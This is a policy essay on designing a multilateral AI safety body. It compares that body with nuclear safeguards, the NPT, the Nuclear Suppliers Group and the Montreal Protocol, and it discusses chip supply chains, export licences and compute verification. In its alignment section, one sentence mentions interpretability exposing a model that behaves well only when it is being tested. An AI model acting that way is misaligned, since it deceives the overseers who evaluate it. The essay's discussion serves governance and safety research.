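# How a multilateral body could set AI safety rules, coordinate chip export controls and fund alignment research

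## What a multilateral AI safety body would do

A multilateral AI safety body would set binding safety rules for advanced AI, coordinate who may buy the chips that such AI runs on, and fund shared research on how to make it safe. No existing institution does all three. Proposals often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that the search for one institution had faded less than a year later, and that many experts came to expect several overlapping ones.

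Binding rules would require governments to make AI developers follow certain practices, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and protecting its files from theft. Under chip coordination, the countries that make AI chips, or the machines used to produce them, would agree on which buyers get export licences. For shared research, countries would pool money, computing power and staff for work that every country can use but no single country has enough reason to fund.

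### The four models of 2023

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It lists eight functions that an international institution might perform and sorts them into four models.

A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The climate panel's assessment drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is one precedent, though aviation changes far more slowly than AI. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced systems for countries that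 lack them, much as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines, but it could also spread dangerous technology. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together in one large laboratory.

None of these models combines all three jobs. Ho and colleagues give rule-making and the control of inputs such as chips to the Governance Organization, and research to the Safety Project. Their examples of possible mergers combine research with the Commission or the Collaborative, but not with the Governance Organization. A body that does all three jobs therefore needs a separate justification.

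### Why proposals join the three jobs

A state that accepts strict limits on AI gives something up, and it may suspect that its rivals will cheat. To encourage states to join, Ho and colleagues suggest that members could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. They also mention that states could penalize those that stay out by restricting imports of AI from countries the institution has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Tracking chips could also help detect cheating, because training an advanced model takes a great many of them, and inspectors who know where they are have a fair idea of where to look.

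The body would fund research because safety rules and chip controls both need tools, some of which do not exist yet. A ban on releasing models with dangerous capabilities requires a test that finds those capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls assume three abilities: verifying who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping barred buyers from renting equivalent computing power or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls supply none of these abilities. Safety rules would also make chip controls easier to justify, since a government can more easily defend refusing a sale because the buyer's country ignores an agreed safety standard than because that country is a competitor.

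Combining these jobs in one body is difficult because they call for different members. Safety rules for the most advanced AI would achieve little without China, while today's chip controls exist largely to keep chips from China. Ho and colleagues note that like-minded states may prefer to form a club, which decides faster but finds it harder to enlist others later. The Carnegie Endowment sees this as a reason to keep the tasks separate, so that each can have the membership that suits it. A joint body would be worthwhile only if the reward outweighed the conflict, and the size of the reward depends on who can make AI chips without help.

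### The chip supply chain

An AI chip passes through several companies and countries before it is used. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a typical case. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip with specialised software supplied mainly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Nvidia then contracts another company, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to manufacture it.

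TSMC prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that DUV machines need more steps to print the same pattern, with more chances of error. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it says it has never shipped one to China (Outlook India, *The AI Race*).

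The finished processor does the calculations but needs data at great speed. That data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three companies make by stacking memory chips. TSMC joins the memory and processor into one unit in a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron build the units into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated these steps are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The table combines those scores with market shares from Akimitsu and the research group Epoch AI, which is also the source of most of the figures on China.

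| Step | Leading suppliers | Index | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (US), about 86% | No figure | Huawei's best chip has about half the power of Nvidia's H100 of 2022 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | About 10,000 | Prototype light source only |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | No figure | SMIC packs in half as many transistors per area as TSMC |
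| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US), together almost 100% | 4,174 | CXMT is raising output from a low base |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | Large industry in ordinary assembly and testing |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US), 71% of AI computing power | 1,410 for cloud services | Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds |

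A body that wanted to count AI chips would probably do best to monitor memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor silicon, most of which goes into other products. Inspectors at packaging plants would therefore see nearly every AI chip while disrupting little other production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes an enforcement scheme based on this concentration. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre, governments would by default refuse transfers outside the scheme, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

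China is the main exception, and a growing one. In July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that the country had begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines. It is much further behind on EUV. A Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October, and Li (2026) put mass production three to five years away in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

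Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100 equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Memory is Huawei's tightest limit. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one of China's leading AI data centres at 81,000 H100 equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives this as 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

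These are modelled estimates, and some analysts expect China to catch up sooner. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Kwang and Lee that Beijing can fund its chip industry without worrying about returns, which makes it partly immune to sanctions. Still, on Epoch AI's numbers, access to foreign chips should remain a worthwhile reward until at least 2030, though its value after that is much less certain. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), raises the related worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry as a member and then leave.

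Two further facts limit what controls on chip shipments can achieve. First, Chinese companies rent chips located in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that these rentals are equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Miller, in *The chip war's next battleground*, reports that the US government imposed heavy restrictions on this access in November 2026. Second, other countries depend on China for chip materials. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. According to Akimitsu's analysis, gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a price rise barely changes the total, but a manufacturer who cannot get the metal cannot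 make the chip.

### How an export licence works

Governments control chips through export licences. An exporter checks whether its product matches an entry on the national control list. The US list covers AI chips under entries 3A090 and 4A090, which define them by performance. The main measure, total processing performance, multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it would score 8,000.

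If the product matches and the destination requires a licence, the company applies to the licensing agency (the Bureau of Industry and Security in the United States) and names the buyer and the intended use. The agency approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. For example, according to ServerNews, the US government has since January 2026 considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China if the exporter shows that American buyers will not lose out, the Chinese customer adopts compliance procedures, and the chips are independently tested in the United States. A body that tied chip exports to safety would add a condition, such as proof that the buyer follows the agreed rules on testing AI models.

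### Alignment and defence research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines the calculations inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. This could expose a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Defence research develops ways to protect society from harmful AI or its misuse, whoever built it. One example is using an AI system to find and repair security flaws in power grid software.

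The difference matters to a funder because the two kinds of work carry different risks. Interpretability researchers need a model's internal files, which companies guard closely, although Ho and colleagues think much of this work can use older and less sensitive models. Outsiders can develop many safety tests with only an ordinary customer's access. Defence work may need the most capable systems, and a system that can find flaws in a power grid to repair them can also find them for an attacker. A shared fund would have to decide which results to publish and which to hold back.

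### Legal forms

A treaty organisation, such as the World Trade Organization, is founded on an agreement that creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. States that stay out have no duties under it, and most treaties allow members to leave. The organisation can be small. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals and precedents, includes treaty secretariats that do little more than support a convention. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that binding treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

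Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but UN bodies can seldom compel member states to act. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. Some UN agencies have their own founding treaties, so they are both UN bodies and treaty-based organizations.

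In an informal suppliers' group, governments whose companies make a sensitive product agree on a common list of goods to control, and each writes the list into its own export law. The agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, but exporters who break the national laws face penalties. The group can act quickly if its members agree, but it has no authority over producers outside it.

In a network of agencies, national regulators or AI safety institutes share methods and test results, and each uses the powers that its own law gives it. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues for this form over a central agency because AI changes too fast for one institution to follow, and because the failure of one part of a network does not stop the rest. The Carnegie Endowment also expects many institutions, but it acknowledges more openly that with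 nobody in charge, gaps open up and states choose whichever forum suits them. These problems may be tolerable for research and testing. They are more serious for chip access, because somebody has to decide whether a country has earned its chips, and a country that one supplier turns down will try the next.

### Four tests for any such body

Whatever its legal form, an institution's chances of successfully setting AI safety rules, coordinating chip export controls and funding alignment research depend on who joins, how members make decisions, how compliance is checked, and who pays.

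To coordinate chip export controls, the body has to include the few states that dominate the supply chain, above all the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. It also has to include the states whose companies build the most advanced AI if it is to set safety rules.

Decision rules determine whether a body can act against a member's wishes. LawAI lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions for any AI institution. Consensus reassures powerful states but lets any one of them block a new rule. Majority voting would prevent this, though those states may then decide not to join.

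Checks on compliance range from mild to intrusive. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. ICAO reviews whether governments have adopted good regulations, and IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder, and note that negotiators never secured a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

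Funding is a problem mainly for research. Ho and colleagues describe AI safety as a public good, which states and companies tend to underfund because they benefit whether or not they contribute. A multilateral body can charge its members by formula, ask for voluntary pledges or raise money from industry. Pledges are the easiest to obtain but leave the largest donors free to withdraw when they dislike a decision.

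## Nuclear controls: the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' group

Nuclear energy is the usual precedent for AI because governments already make the sale of nuclear material depend on inspection. Inspectors from the IAEA, founded in 1957, check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges most states to let them in and forbids members to export nuclear material that will not be under inspection. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, agree on which goods to restrict and on what terms. Governments created these arrangements one at a time, without an overall design, after rejecting a plan for a single authority that would have done nearly everything.

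### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control them. The committee's advisers, led by David Lilienthal with J. Robert Oppenheimer as their physicist, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own every uranium and thorium mine, run the plants that could make bomb material, and license harmless uses to governments. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) traces the focus on mines to Oppenheimer's view that control could not rest on secrecy. Even people who know how to build a bomb need uranium, and experts then thought the ore was rare. The authority would also do its own research, since an agency that only policed others might not recognise a new danger. The proposal came closer than any later nuclear body to combining rules, control of inputs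 and research.

Bernard Baruch, who had advised several presidents, presented the plan to the UN in June 1946 and added a demand for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, with no veto in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the advisers had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid signalling distrust of the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's version, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and introducing measures to check the ban afterwards. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's version on 30 December by ten votes to none, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council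 meant that the plan went no further.

The veto got most of the attention at the time, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider it strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke such a treaty, the other members could respond as they liked, up to and including war, whatever the voting rule. They point to so many deeper obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. One was that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Another obstacle was that any inspection scheme thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to the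 Soviet state.

Neither government wanted a deal badly enough to solve these problems. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium ore and the industry to use poor ore. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, he approved a call for international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the Soviet proposals for omitting inspection. This does not necessarily mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up a bomb of his own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

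*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. This fits the Soviet objection to inspectors but fits the American position less well. American officials saw little reason to hurry because they thought they were far ahead.

### An agency with two tasks

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The IAEA began on that basis in 1957. It was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, and it mostly oversees material that belongs to others. Summerscales notes that by the time the IAEA began, uranium had turned out to be too common for anyone to control every mine.

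Article II of the IAEA's Statute tasks the agency with spreading the benefits of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. A member that wants a reactor can ask the agency for material, equipment or expertise, and must accept inspection of the project in return. At first, these safeguards covered little beyond such projects, because the agency could inspect elsewhere only if states asked it to.

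Where safeguards do apply, the Statute gives inspectors access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. If they find a violation, the Director General passes their report to the Board of Governors, which tells the state to correct it and informs all members and the UN Security Council. The Board can also suspend assistance and ask for materials back. It decides most questions by simple majority, so no single member can block a finding, but it always includes the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Members fund inspections through compulsory dues on a scale modelled on the UN's, and a member two years behind loses its vote. The IAEA's decision rules and funding are stronger than those of most international bodies, but its enforcement is weak because only the Security Council can oblige every state to impose sanctions, and the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still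 applies there.

Promoting peaceful nuclear technology also carries the risk that recipients will go on to build weapons. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance and later did so. An AI body that rewarded its members with computing power would run a similar risk.

### The treaty's trade condition

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, made inspection a general duty. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right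 to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. Because this duty falls on the seller, a country outside the treaty must still accept inspections of any reactor fuel it buys from a member. Proposals for AI chip agreements copy this clause, with chips in place of nuclear material.

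The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty to accept inspection. They open some civilian facilities to the IAEA under voluntary agreements and can withdraw material from safeguards. The agency's conclusion for 2024 about these states covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that the material there had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

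### How inspectors count material

To judge how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. For uranium, the quantity depends on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 above the 0.7% found in nature. The table gives the main figures and the glossary's estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

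| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

At a plant that makes reactor fuel enriched to 4%, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium. The operator adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and compares the result with the stock it measures at the end of the period. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors then check the figures, because an operator could cheat by understating receipts, borrowing material from another plant during the inspection or replacing fuel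 assemblies with dummies.

The inspectors aim to establish that nobody has removed a significant quantity, either gradually over the accounting period or all at once. How often they visit depends partly on how quickly the material could be converted for use in a bomb. Plutonium metal could be in bomb form within ten days, so it needs much more frequent checks than low-enriched uranium.

The figures depend partly on budgets. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium as the minimum for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Switching to 4 kg would require the IAEA, which Moore describes as chronically underfunded, to inspect about twice as often. A threshold can evidently be useful for decades without being exactly right.

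### The suppliers' group

The treaty did not list the equipment that required safeguards, so in 1971 several exporting states formed the Zangger Committee to draw up a "Trigger List" of such items, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Under the committee's conditions, described in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, buyers had to promise not to make explosives, accept IAEA safeguards and impose the same terms on any resale. The list covered goods but not know-how. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, stayed outside the committee.

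In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had sold it the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately called the American safeguards "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). He chose a quiet meeting of the main exporters over a large public conference. The founders of the suppliers' group were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

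France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats feared joining what would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves". But Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger promised that the group would act only by consensus, and France agreed to take part. As a result, the group's guidelines called for "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology but left out full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. The members could not agree on what to do next, and in 1978 they stopped meeting.

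The group now has 48 members and is the largest multilateral export control group, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes it as a voluntary association with no formal way to enforce its guidelines. But members notify each other when they refuse to license certain goods, and a member considering the same sale is supposed to consult the one that refused. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one supplier to get the goods from another.

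### Iraq, North Korea and India

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors were checking the nuclear material it declared, but it was also running a secret weapons programme. It did this largely by buying dual-use goods, which are industrial products that also have nuclear uses. The suppliers' guidelines did not cover these goods. The discovery of the programme around the 1991 Gulf War led the suppliers to meet again, and in 1992 they agreed to control 67 categories of dual-use goods and to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

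The IAEA strengthened its safeguards with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access to places where it has declared no nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, but by about 2021 it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The IAEA acknowledged at the time that funding for safeguards had not kept pace with demand.

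The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no automatic penalty for a state that builds up its nuclear capabilities as a member and then leaves, and better inspection could not close this gap. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council the following year. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

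The suppliers' group decides by consensus, so one member can block a decision. In September 2008 the group, which had formed in response to India's nuclear test, exempted India from its requirement of full-scope safeguards. This gave India, by then a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, access to nuclear trade without the condition the group set for others. India has since applied to join the group, but China has blocked it, and stated in 2019 that India must first sign the treaty. Any member could have blocked the 2008 exemption in the same way, but none held out.

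### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which grew out of a workshop on several international bodies, concludes that it matters more which functions AI governance needs than which existing institution it most resembles. Microsoft has a stake in the answer, since it would be among the companies under inspection. But the nuclear record gives Microsoft's view some support, because inspection and export policy ended up in different institutions with different members.

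*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed case for the comparison. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Controls could also be narrow, since Belfield and co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. Belfield's figures, which Epoch AI's findings on memory and packaging support, are more convincing than Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 judgement that the nuclear supply chain was easier to control without disrupting industry.

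It is unclear how long chip suppliers will remain concentrated in the United States and allied countries. Belfield expected this to continue for the foreseeable future, but China's chip industry is growing, and the export controls give it a reason to grow faster. In 1946 the Americans also thought they controlled a scarce input that their rival lacked the industry to replace, and they were proved wrong within three years.

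Chips also go out of date quickly, which Belfield counts as an advantage. A company has to keep buying new generations to stay at the frontier, so a cut-off takes effect within a few years. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and North Korea could leave the treaty with a usable stock. A state that left a chip agreement would fall behind unless it could make its own chips. It may still be dangerous, though, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so an old stock of chips could eventually train a system that once required new ones. Belfield concedes that major advances in algorithms, or in training across many separate sites, would weaken the case.

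Large data centres are hard to hide. Belfield projects that the biggest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. But finding a data centre does not tell inspectors what its chips are computing. A state making a bomb from reactor fuel has to move or process the material, which inspectors can look for, whereas a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without moving anything. Belfield suggests sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with an undeclared run would respond late. No agency has experience with such methods comparable to the IAEA's decades of nuclear inspections.

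AI also has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that counts as a significant quantity. Belfield reports that by 2024, a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. If an Nvidia H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 29,000 of them would reach this total in 100 days, and 2,900 in 1,000 days, so an inspector would have to track time as well as chips. The threshold is also supposed to rise so that it catches only the largest models, while better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for any particular dangerous ability. Moore's account of the significant quantity suggests that an AI limit could be approximate and still useful, but inspections would be much harder to run around a limit that had to change every year.

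Belfield gives the least complete answers to objections about the economy and private ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, and that its commercial value was then unclear. Companies lead AI development, and businesses everywhere already use AI. Inspectors would see valuable trade secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason, and proposes limiting visits to random checks for tampering at the largest sites. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If they are right, the leading states have less reason to accept a limit on AI than they had to accept one on warheads.

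Belfield also replies to critics who think the IAEA is a poor model because it has failed, arguing that it is successful by most assessments and that 92% of UN members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, because joining alone commits a state to little. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, four of them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody can know how many would have them without the treaty.

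Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argued in July 2026 that an AI agency like the IAEA is politically possible. The United States and China dominate advanced AI and show little willingness to let outsiders into their laboratories, but an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union looked just as unlikely in 1953, and the IAEA opened four years later. Accascina proposes starting with a small UN unit that would test AI models under voluntary agreements, as British and American institutes already do. The history is less encouraging than this suggests, because in 1957 Washington and Moscow agreed mainly to the inspection of other countries. The IAEA's model agreement for inspecting all of a state's nuclear material came only in the early 1970s, and it was for states without nuclear weapons. A similar AI agency could reassure the United States and China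 about everyone else, but those two countries most need checking, and they would decide for themselves what inspectors may see.

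## The Montreal Protocol: one treaty with limits, trade bans and a shared fund

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) put nearly all the measures to protect the ozone layer into one treaty and made the largest producers cut first. Nuclear controls, by contrast, ended up in several institutions, and the strongest states escaped the main limits. The protocol combines binding limits, bans on trade with countries outside the treaty and, since 1990, a shared fund. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world. The treaty shows that one institution can do several of the jobs proposed for an AI body, although its fund pays for compliance, not research.

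### From a research pledge to binding cuts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, were the main cause of ozone loss. In the upper atmosphere, they destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. The same year, a British Antarctic Survey team reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every southern spring. The blog essay *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that the team at first suspected that its instruments were faulty. NASA then confirmed the finding from satellite readings that its software had flagged as errors.

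The first binding limits, agreed in September 1987, were modest. The original text, published by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each industrialised country's CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989. The limit was then to fall to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so the burden of building a majority fell on its opponents.

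By 1992 the parties had already agreed to end CFC consumption in industrialised countries in 1996. Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. The table shows the current schedules. Two of its four groups are chemicals that industry adopted to replace CFCs and that turned out to be harmful too.

| Substances | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
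|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| Halons (fire extinguishers) | Zero from 1994 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs (early substitutes, which still damage ozone) | Zero from 2020, apart from some servicing until 2030 | Zero from 2030, apart from some servicing until 2040 |
| HFCs (later substitutes, which warm the climate) | 15% of baseline from 2036 | 20% of baseline from 2045, or 15% from 2047 for a second group |

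Each limit applies to a weighted total. For chemicals that damage ozone, a country multiplies the tonnes of each by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage it does compared with CFC-11, and adds up the results for the group. A thousand tonnes of CFC-11, with a potential of 1.0, and a thousand tonnes of CFC-115, with a potential of 0.6, count as 1,600. For HFCs, the multiplier is global warming potential, and the total is in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Weighting lets a country begin with whichever chemical in a group is cheapest to replace. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't reduce it by closing a factory and importing the same amount of the chemical. The parties can agree to exempt uses they consider essential.

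### Tightening the limits by majority vote

Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Based on their reports, any party can propose a tighter limit, which the secretariat must circulate six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties have to seek consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough. In the 1987 text, that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the biggest users. An amendment agreed in 1990 instead requires it to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice goes out, without ratification by any parliament.

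This procedure, called adjustment, works only for substances already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new substance requires an amendment. According to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, amendments bind only the states that ratify them. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers HFCs, had 176 of a possible 198 ratifications by November 2026.

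The parties seem never to have used their power to outvote each other. In July 2026, when two countries were competing for one committee seat, the Ozone Secretariat's meeting record included a warning that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's history. All the earlier tightening had therefore happened by agreement. The majority rule may still have helped, since a government that knows it can lose a vote has a reason to settle. A reluctant government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group lacks that reason because any one member can block a decision.

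### The cost of staying outside

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the rules on trade with countries that have not joined the treaty. Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. They also agreed to list products containing these chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-members, except that members who formally objected to the list were exempt. Members must discourage the export of production technology to non-members and must not subsidise it. The treaty left open whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents.

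A country without CFC factories would lose its suppliers if it stayed out of the treaty. A country with factories could supply itself but could not sell the chemicals, or many of the products containing them, to members. Members made up most of the market from the start, because the treaty could take effect only after states representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Each country that joined later further reduced the trade open to those still outside.

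The same trade bans would apply to a member that left, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such penalty for withdrawal. The bans also put pressure on members that refuse to ratify an amendment, since Article 4 treats them as non-parties for the substances that amendment covers. But a non-party can keep trading if it submits its data and the members find that it is meeting the limits. This exemption makes the bans easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer, because they penalise a state's conduct rather than its refusal to sign.

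The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the treaty's success to its mix of incentives and penalties. The effect of the trade bans alone is harder to establish, because the fund arrived at almost the same time. China and India, the two largest developing countries, had not signed when Britain printed the treaty in March 1990. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the industrialised countries had agreed to pay, so the money probably mattered to them at least as much as the threat of trade bans.

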